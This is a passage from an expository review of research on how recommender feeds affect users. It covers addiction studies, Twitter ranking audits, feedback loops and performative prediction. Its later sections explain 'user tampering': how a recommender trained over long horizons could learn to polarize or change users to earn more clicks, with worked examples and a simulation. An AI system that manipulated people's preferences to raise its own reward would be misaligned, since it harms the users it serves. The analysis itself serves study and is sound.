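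In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested self-control more directly, with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app for limiting their own future screen time, and they cut their use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A person with a single consistent set of preferences would have no use for such a limit, because she could stop when she wanted to. The researchers paid another group to use the apps less, which reduced use by 56 minutes a day. Some of that reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

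The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that most use does not come from self-control problems. The estimate depends on their economic model, but the limits people voluntarily set are direct evidence that many use these apps more than they want to.

### Twitter's feed against two alternatives

Allcott's experiments changed how much people used the apps, not the order of posts, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied the ranking itself. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, hiding them from view during collection. The researchers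 also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

Each participant then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For every tweet, they answered questions about what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about hostility and their view of each political side.

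The table below gives the main differences between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A positive number means more in the engagement feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | n/a | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | n/a | −0.17 |
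| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed was clearly angrier and more hostile. Readers felt more of all four emotions that the survey covered, including happiness. The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a company testing for retention would favour pleasant feelings. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

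The evidence on satisfaction is more mixed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to what users say they want, which fits the results for political tweets well. But across all tweets, people preferred the engagement feed by a small margin. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so what people did and what they said weakly agree overall and differ mainly on political tweets.

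The researchers also built a third feed. For each person, they scored about twenty tweets and kept the top ten. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, and its readers were happier.

It achieved this mostly by showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own camp, but about as much towards their opponents as before. So asking people what they want can produce a calmer feed that exposes them to fewer opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not favour the reader's own side in this way.

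The third feed was chosen from only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its tweets. There may be many more civil tweets by opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the audit measured their reactions to single tweets at one point in time. It did not test whether ranking changes people's political attitudes over months, which other experiments address.

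### A jury's view of product design

The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 concerned one user, though it is sometimes treated as proof that recommendation algorithms are harmful. The user, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* that the jury found both companies negligent and their negligence a substantial factor in the harm. The jury set damages at $3 million, plus another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta is to pay 70% of the total and Google, which owns YouTube, the rest.

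Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled yet on the appeals filed in July. The companies argue that they are protected by the First Amendment and by Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and avoided blaming posts. Judge Kuhl accepted the distinction, writing that there was substantial evidence Meta's design had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). The verdict is therefore a legal finding about how two companies designed their products. The jury did not measure the added effect of the ranking,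 which Milli and colleagues did measure, or compare Kaley's feed with a different one.

Design and content may also be harder to separate than the ruling implies. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the effect of autoplay depends on how strongly the content makes people want more, much as an automatic refill matters more for chips than for salad.

A single verdict is also a poor guide to the thousands of similar cases. The second test case ended in July when the plaintiff, a Florida minor who had settled with the other defendants, dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Meta had argued that he used Instagram for an average of only 8.5 minutes a day, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in the article, put little weight on any of these results until the appeal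 courts rule. Jury selection in another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

### Asking people what they think

Platforms can reasonably reply that they don't rely on engagement alone. X subtracts points for predicted mutes and reports, YouTube uses survey responses, and Kuaishou lowers the reward for videos from content farms. Many apps also have a "not interested" button, which works much like the signal in Shirali's model.

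A company can survey users about only a tiny fraction of what they see, so it trains a model to predict the answers it doesn't have. The company asks a small sample of users a question, such as whether a video was worth their time. Each answer becomes a label, just as a click does, and the model learns to predict these labels from the user's history and the video's features. It can then estimate an answer for every user and video, even for people who have never filled in a survey, and the ranker adds this estimate to its weighted sum.

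Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a thousand people watch a video, and 600 of them are satisfied with it. If 5% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 2% of the others do, the company receives 30 positive answers and 8 negative ones. It concludes that 79% of viewers were satisfied, when the real figure is 60%.

If the same thing happened with every video, the satisfaction scores would be too high but would still rank the videos correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the pattern differs between videos. Suppose video B satisfies 70% of its viewers, and its satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer the survey. B then gets an accurate score of 70% and ranks below A, even though a larger share of B's viewers were satisfied.

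Engineers can partly correct for uneven survey response rates by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. YouTube used the same idea, importance weighting, to learn from old logs. The correction works for differences that the company can see, such as how active a user is, but not if, among otherwise similar users, those who regret the last hour are the ones who close the app without answering. The company can't tell from logs alone whether that is happening.

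Survey answers may also be less thoughtful than companies hope. Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech* points out that giving feedback doesn't necessarily involve critical self-reflection, especially when apps ask for it constantly. A user might, for example, tap a star rating just to close the box.

Even so, these signals seem to help companies keep their users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public evidence and concludes that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, but that quality ratings and surveys about individual items can increase it further. It also finds that few people use the controls that platforms offer.

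*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies "tolerance", which is when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realizes that she doesn't want it and carries on anyway. Most systems log the click as a success. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration.

The researchers then looked for behavioural signs of tolerance, such as clicking on a product without buying it or watching only a little of a video. On a video platform with millions of users, they changed the training labels so that these actions no longer counted as ordinary signs of interest. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67% in live tests. Kuaishou's much more elaborate system for training on return visits raised it by 0.053%. The comparison is rough because the platforms differ and 0.67% is the best of several results, but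 correcting a misleading label can apparently improve retention at least as much as training on longer-term outcomes.

This approach also avoids some of the problems with surveys. Engineers use the questions to learn which behaviour to distrust, then look for that behaviour in every user's logs. The labels are still guesses, though, because a person who watches only a few seconds of a recipe may have found what she needed.

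Retention is an awkward test of all these signals because, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, people may also return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives. A survey model that makes people happier will easily pass a launch test if it also keeps them coming back, but it may fail if it lets them leave sooner. A company that launches only what raises retention would never find out how many such improvements it had rejected.

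### Is satisfying preferences the right goal?

All these repairs aim to estimate what people want more accurately. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question whether success at this would justify recommender systems. They observe that researchers usually describe these systems as estimating people's preferences and then recommending items that are good for them. This technical description is also a moral justification, because it treats satisfying preferences as the measure of how well someone's life is going.

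Khosrowi and Beck call this justification undertheorized and defective. They argue that most research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories contradicted by decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy. They doubt that recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they propose a research programme to provide better foundations.

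A defender of recommender systems can reply that something has to decide which of several billion videos appears first, and hardly anyone would prefer a random selection. Milli's participants also slightly preferred the engagement feed to the chronological one. If these systems only need to be better than the available alternatives, rough evidence about preferences may be enough to judge them, without first settling what welfare is.

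The defender can also point out that the case against engagement itself relies on preferences. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, Allcott and colleagues let people limit their own use, and Kleinberg and colleagues favor what people want on reflection. This evidence suggests that companies have been satisfying the wrong preferences, not that preferences don't matter, and better data could reduce that problem.

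This second answer seems right but incomplete, and a defender who gives it concedes a good deal to Khosrowi and Beck. Once she admits that some preferences count more than others, she needs a reason for choosing between them, and she can't get that reason from more data. The third Twitter feed, for example, gave people more of what they said they wanted, which included hearing less from their political opponents. Someone who thinks that was bad for them has to appeal to something other than their stated preferences.

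Tech Policy Press suggests using the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. By that standard, a recommender system might succeed if it left people better informed or more able to pursue their own plans. But a company or a regulator would have to decide which capabilities matter, and someone who thinks recommenders should follow users' preferences can fairly object that users should decide that themselves. This objection is weaker if the feed helped to form those preferences.

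## How recommendations change the data the system learns from

A feed can change the data its model learns from even if it doesn't shape anyone's preferences. People can click only on what they see, dissatisfied users leave, and creators make more of whatever did well. All three affect the data used to train the next version of the model.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. The term excludes changes that would happen anyway. For example, if engineers train a crash-prediction system on summer driving, its winter data will include snowy roads whatever it predicts.

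### New users or new reactions

The data can shift because different people use the service, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a news app has 500 partisan readers, who click on 30% of inflammatory stories, and 500 moderate readers, who click on 10%. The overall click rate for these stories is 20%. If the app fills its feed with them and 300 of the moderates leave, the rate rises to 24%, so the system's measured performance improves even though the remaining readers click at the same rates as before.

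The data can also shift because the same people start to respond differently to the same material, which is called concept shift. For example, people tend to find a false news story more accurate if they have already seen it, so they may also become more interested in such stories.

Either change can appear in the logs as a rising click rate. A company can partly tell the two changes apart by following the same users over time, though it learns little this way about the people who left.

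Neither kind of shift is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. The system has changed its own data and made its predictions false, which is what its designers wanted. When a listener comes to love jazz because an app recommended it, that is also concept shift, and few people would object. But the designers of a collision alarm agree on what counts as success, while the designers of a feed can't tell from a rise in clicks whether they have achieved it.

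### Retraining until the predictions come true

Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In the paper, D(θ) denotes the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

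Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, each new model is the one that best fits the data produced under the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Suppose users would click on a certain kind of video 20% of the time if the system had no influence on them. But the higher the system's estimate of their interest, the more often it shows these videos, and this raises their interest by half of the estimate:

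interest = 0.2 + 0.5 × estimate

The engineers start with the correct figure of 0.2 and retrain after each round.

| Round | Estimate in use | Resulting interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4, the only value at which the estimate and the interest agree (0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4). Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model. Engineers who checked its predictions against users' clicks would find them accurate, but they couldn't tell from this check that users' interest had doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

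Each round of retraining fits the model to the latest data, and nothing in the procedure aims to raise interest. A system that minimized error while accounting for its own influence would behave differently. If engineers measure error as the squared difference between the prediction and what the user does (1 for a click, 0 for no click), the stable model has an average error of 0.24. A model that always predicted 0 would leave interest at 0.2 and have an average error of 0.2. Its estimate would be wrong, but its users would be easier to predict because they would click less often. Retraining doesn't find this solution because each round ignores the model's effect on the data.

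Retraining doesn't always lead to stable estimates either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. In the example, interest must rise by less than the full amount of the estimate. If it rose by the full amount, every round would push the estimate higher until users clicked on everything. The estimates can also swing back and forth for ever, as they might if drivers avoided whichever road an app had just predicted would be busy.

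Later work has relaxed these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which mentions recommender systems as a natural case, proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability no matter how the data respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that the stable result may be a mixture of models, from which the system draws one at random before making its predictions. Stability only means that the predictions fit the data they produce, so a stable feed could be good or bad for its users.

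The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. Under this assumption, interest would drop straight back to 0.2 if the company in the example went back to a neutral feed, but in practice people who have acquired a taste may keep it.

### What feedback loops do to simulated users

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interests build up over time. Each simulated user has an interest score for each item. She has a 50% chance of clicking on an item at a score of 0 and a 73% chance at a score of 1. For a typical reinforcing item, the score rises by a small step when she clicks and falls by the same step when she doesn't.

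With a step of 0.01, a score of 1 therefore rises by an average of about 0.005 each time the system shows the item, and a score of −1 falls by the same amount, so mild likes and dislikes both grow stronger. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in an item will move arbitrarily far from its starting point if the system keeps showing it.

They then simulated five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, with each choosing five items per round from a pool of 100. With every recommender except the one that chose at random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items.

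A recommender with perfect information about a user's current interests changed them faster than two that had to learn them from her clicks. Adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender's choices made her interests change even faster, because it sometimes recommended items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change. Her interests changed fastest when the recommender chose items by how quickly her interest in them would grow, which also produced the most clicks in the long run.

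The best remedies in the simulation were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. Most video platforms have plenty of new items, but in the theory an item can also be a whole category, and a platform can't keep inventing new categories.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that clicks reinforce interest. In this model, even random recommendations slowly push interests to extremes. In a simpler version where interest tends to return to a middle level, it settles there whatever the system recommends. People do get tired of things, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly. Their simulation shows what would happen if exposure reinforced interest, but not how often it does.

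Users' behaviour can also narrow while their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one, partly because she expected to like it and partly because it was near the top of her list. The system then treated her choice as evidence of her taste. The logs thus mixed what users liked with what the system had put in front of them, a problem called algorithmic confounding.

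To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each one with the user the system rated most similar. They then calculated the share of items chosen by either user that both had chosen. If two users have chosen ten items each and five are the same, that share is 5 out of 15, or a third. The researchers compared these figures with those for an ideal recommender that used everyone's true preferences.

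With recommenders that were trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen with the ideal recommender. When retrained after every step, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. The effect grew with each round, but users didn't get items they liked any better. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours', which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose the most.

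In a preliminary test, weighting the logged choices to correct for the recommendations, much as YouTube did with its old logs, made users less alike and improved their choices.

*Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an experiment on real users, compared an algorithm's recommendations with posts shared by users' peers. The algorithm showed people less novel content, but they engaged with novel content so much more often that the content they engaged with was more novel overall. A narrower feed therefore doesn't always lead to narrower consumption. This doesn't directly contradict Chaney and colleagues, who compared recommender systems with an ideal recommender rather than with sharing by peers.

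### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

In both simulations, the recommender doesn't change the items. On real platforms, people make the items and can see which ones do well. YouTube creators try to please an algorithm whose workings they can't see, according to *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), a study of a Reddit feed. Changes in what creators post are also a form of covariate shift, because posts are part of the system's input.

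Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people debating whether feeds change readers' beliefs overlook how feeds change what gets posted. Users learn from the ranking which posts spread and adjust what they post, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. A feed could therefore make a platform's content worse even if it hardly changed readers' opinions in experiments.

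X's ranking formula, for example, rewards a post for its predicted chance of getting a reply, and people often reply because they are angry. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said X had responded by boosting the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends. Without such a change, anyone who wants a larger audience has a reason to make strangers angry.

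Creators can change the data even if the company never retrains its model. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this with one language model that ranked documents, another that repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third that judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became a poorer guide to quality, although the ranking model stayed the same. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that existing search or recommender systems have the same effect.

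Ranking can also encourage creators to do better work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model of this effect. In the model, if a recommender shows viewers their favourite category regardless of quality, creators have no reason to make an effort and quality collapses. If the recommender instead requires a minimum quality, talented creators do just enough to reach it and the others give up.

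The model also implies that a platform may benefit some viewers by showing other viewers videos that aren't quite worth their time, because the extra audience encourages creators to make better videos. A company that judges a ranking only by how people react to existing videos could therefore choose the feed that is best for current viewers but leads to worse videos later.

### A campaign to make people go to sleep

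*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied the feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. To reduce unhealthy late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group, and the researchers analysed 100,000 people from this group and 100,000 from the control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for treated users. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each person received at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with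 2% of the control group.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. These averages cover the whole treatment group, most of which never received a reminder. For people who received one because of the boost, the implied increases are 93% and 14%. Those effects are surprisingly large for a single video of under thirty seconds, and the experiment is worth repeating on another platform.

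Two checks suggest that the boost was the cause. It made no detectable difference to people who didn't open the app at night during the campaign, or to the viewing of live streams, which the boost didn't apply to. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before, late-night use may have fallen slightly, so the reminders might have worked as intended for some users.

The effects continued after the platform removed the boost. The researchers' week-by-week analysis, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself, shows how they faded:

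| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The evidence for the later increases in total use is fairly weak, but the increase in late-night use is clear in every week.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the campaign revealed tastes the recommender had underestimated. If the system wrongly estimates that a user has little interest in celebrities, it rarely shows her videos of them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The boost showed her a video that the system would normally have left out. Her reaction became training data, and the recommender changed her feed to suit her better.

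They express this in a model where the user's true taste for a type of content is θ, and the share of that content in her feed is λ. The quality of the match is:

A = 1 − (θ − λ)²

She watches more when the match is better. Suppose her true taste is 0.9 but the system estimates 0.5 and sets the share to 0.5, so the match is 0.84. The system changes her feed only if new data move its estimate by more than a threshold, say 0.1. Ordinary data might move the estimate by 0.04, which would leave her feed unchanged. If data from the campaign move it by 0.2, the system raises the share to 0.7 and the match improves to 0.96. The share stays at 0.7 after the campaign, and she keeps watching more.

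This can happen without anyone designing the recommender to keep people awake. The employees who ran the campaign publicly wanted the opposite, and the remaining step was a routine update on new data. This falls short of user tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences to increase later engagement.

### Did the campaign reveal tastes or change them?

The model assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it can't be used to answer this question. But the changes in the feed do support the idea that the recommender learned something. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, and the share of anime rose by 2.5%. The share of videos about cars fell by 1.8%, and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside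 celebrity videos before the experiment.

Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, though, which is odd if the main discovery was that people liked celebrities. Some of the shift might also have come from the extra hours at night, if people watch different things then.

The researchers considered whether the reminders had instead worked like advertisements that made people want more celebrity content. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

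videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

Treated users watched a slightly larger share of recommendations in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had created a taste for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for celebrity-related recommendations. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

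They also expected the largest changes in celebrity recommendations among users who had previously received a moderate amount of such content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

This evidence counts against a new taste for celebrities, but less strongly against a new habit of staying up late. The increase in late-night use lasted longer than the increase in total use, as one would expect if some people had got used to going to bed later. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed across 38 categories. But the recommender could have learned about users' tastes while they were forming a habit. The researchers also accept that they can't rule out a general increase in attachment to the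 platform.

A platform could separate these explanations by swapping feeds after such a campaign. If the system had only discovered existing tastes, the control group should watch more as soon as their feeds are updated in the same way, and treated users should return to their earlier level of use if they get their old feeds back. If the campaign had changed people's tastes or habits, some of the extra use should continue after they return to their old feeds. The platform could also show both groups the same randomly chosen videos, so any difference in what they watched would have to come from the users and not their feeds. Luo and colleagues could only compare people whose feeds and experiences had both changed.

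## Why training over longer horizons can reward changing the user

The sleep reminders changed how people used the platform, although nobody had trained the recommender to cause this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that training might more directly teach a recommender to change its users, because the change earns it more clicks later.

Russell (2022) warns in *If We Succeed* that because people's preferences change with experience, any machine that tries to satisfy them may gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He notes that culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences in a similar way for those in power.

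In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that, according to theory and simulations, social media recommender systems maximize clicks by slowly changing people's behaviour until their choices are easier to predict. He said people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so he expected even an algorithm with no political bias to cause polarization.

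### Four premises

Russell's argument depends on four premises:

- Recommendations can change what a user will click on later.
- Some of these changes increase the system's reward.
- Training counts rewards far enough ahead for the increase to outweigh any clicks lost in producing it.
- The learning method can find the strategy that produces the change.

People often overlook the possibility that a system has an incentive but never acts on it. Krueger and colleagues point out that this can happen because the effect is too hard to predict or other ways of earning reward matter more.

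The second premise also needs qualifying, because predictability increases clicks only when it helps the system find items that the user is more likely to click on. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but generates no reward. Suppose a user wants politics on half of her visits and sport on the other half, and clicks on 60% of the items that suit her mood and 10% of the rest. A system that can't predict her mood gets clicks on 35% of its recommendations. If she loses interest in sport and always wants politics, it gets clicks on 60%. It would gain just as much if she always wanted sport, so a user can be predictable without being extreme.

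Russell says the companies' secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that could test his claim. Theory and simulations can show that changing users would increase a system's reward under certain conditions, but not that real platforms meet those conditions. Most of the deployed systems described earlier count rewards over a single video or session.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user clicks on posts from her own political side with probability 0.4 and on posts from the opposing side with probability 0.1. Opposing posts annoy her and make her more loyal to her own side. After seeing ten of them, she clicks on posts from her own side with probability 0.7.

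A system that shows her only favoured posts for 30 steps can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. One that begins with ten opposing posts can expect only 1 click from those, but 20 × 0.7 = 14 from the favoured posts that follow, for a total of 15.

The system loses 3 clicks at the start by changing the user, because each opposing post gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a favoured one would have. Every later step gets 0.3 more clicks than before, so the system needs ten further steps to make up the loss.

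| Steps counted | Favoured posts only | Ten opposing posts first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 12 | 15 |
| 60 | 24 | 36 |

The strategies tie at 20 steps, and with any shorter horizon the system does better by leaving her as she is. A discount factor γ has a similar effect. If the sequence never ended, changing her would be the better strategy only if γ were above about 0.93, where a click ten steps away counts for more than half as much as an immediate one.

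The result also depends on how strongly she reacts. Over 30 steps, the opposing posts have to raise her click rate above 0.55 to be worth showing. If they raised it only to 0.5, the system would get one fewer click by showing them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a person with two possible states of mind. A system can move her from the first to the second but not back, and nothing depends on chance. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without it, then changing her is the best strategy once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually exceeds any one-time loss of reward from making the change.

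Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes such material, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. With a horizon of three or more steps, the highest-scoring strategy is to convert him, because the system scores each step by what Bob likes at that moment. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning score steps in the same way, since a click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

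### Tracing the paths to reward

Nobody has the numbers needed to do arithmetic like this for real users. Researchers can still use a causal influence diagram to ask whether a system could gain anything by changing its users. This is a graph of the system's decisions, its rewards and the other variables in its environment, with arrows showing which affect which. Kasirzadeh and Evans build one for recommender systems.

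They start with what the system can see. At step 1 it has a record S₁ of the user's recent behaviour, and it uses this record to choose a recommendation A₁. The record and the recommendation affect the next record S₂, which includes whether she clicked. The reward R₁ depends on the difference between the two records. One path from the decision to a reward is therefore:

A₁ → S₂ → R₁

This is the path designers intend, in which the system recommends something, the user likes it and the system earns a reward.

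But the records leave something out. Alice and Bob, the two students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons, have identical records and will respond differently to the next article. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the interests and opinions that the record doesn't capture, written here as P. An arrow runs from P₁ to S₂, because a user's interests affect what she clicks on. Another runs from A₁ to P₂, because what she reads may affect her interests. These arrows create a second kind of path:

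A₁ → P₂ → S₃ → R₂

A recommendation can change the user, who then responds differently to the next one. Engineers can't easily remove this feedback by redesigning the system's records of users, because people's interests will affect their clicks however the system describes those interests.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition of the incentive that such a path can create. Treat the whole sequence of recommendations as one decision, and let U be the total reward. Let X_d be the value that a variable X would take if the system made decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy:

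E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the total reward would change when X responded to a different decision while everything else responded to the actual one. In the 30-step example, the best strategy begins with opposing posts and earns 15 clicks. If the user's preferences responded as though she had seen only favoured posts, the same recommendations would earn 1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 clicks. The two totals differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her preferences.

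Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path runs from the decision through X to a reward. Engineers can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers if the diagram has no such path. A path makes the incentive possible but not certain, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

An instrumental control incentive can exist even where changing the user would be a mistake. With a horizon of 15 steps, the best strategy is to show only favoured posts, which earns 6 clicks. If the user's preferences changed as though she had seen ten opposing posts first, the same recommendations would earn 4 + 5 × 0.7 = 7.5. The formal condition therefore holds, even though showing her the opposing posts would reduce the total to 4.5. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans also require a motive. They say a system has an instrumental goal to change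 a variable in a particular way if it has a control incentive on the variable and that change would raise its expected reward.

### What counts as user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests or opinions at some step. In their worked example, user tampering is learnable with a horizon of 30 steps but not with a horizon of 15.

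A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. A system can exploit tampering only if tampering is learnable, but even then it may fail to learn it.

Nobody can run this comparison on a real platform, because it requires users whose preferences never respond to what they see. The definition of user tampering is also broader than the name implies. Suppose a system shows a beginner simple chess videos because people who learn the basics go on to watch hundreds of advanced ones. It wouldn't have done so if the videos couldn't affect her interests, so by this definition it is exploiting user tampering, even though many viewers would call that a good recommendation. The definition covers changes that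 a system makes for the sake of later reward, and people still have to judge which of them are objectionable.

User tampering also differs from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. If a click is worth one point, it is still worth one point after the user becomes more partisan, but the probability that she will click has changed. In reinforcement learning terms, the system has changed the environment's dynamics (how one state leads to the next) but not the reward function.

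Several proposed remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to recommender systems, because they assume that the designers' true intentions are fixed and don't affect what the system observes next. A user's real interests can change, and they must affect what the system observes, or it couldn't learn anything from her clicks.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same process as influence on a reward function, but they use that term for the person's own way of evaluating what she sees. Kasirzadeh and Evans use it for the company's formula for converting clicks into points.

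### A simulation in which polarization pays

To test whether a system would learn to exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. It made 30 recommendations to each user and earned one point per click. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted for about 97% as much as the first. The five users began with these chances of clicking:

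| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers also built in a backlash effect. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way. (For ten opposing posts to raise a click rate from 0.4 to 0.7, as in the worked example, the factor would have to be about 1.06.)

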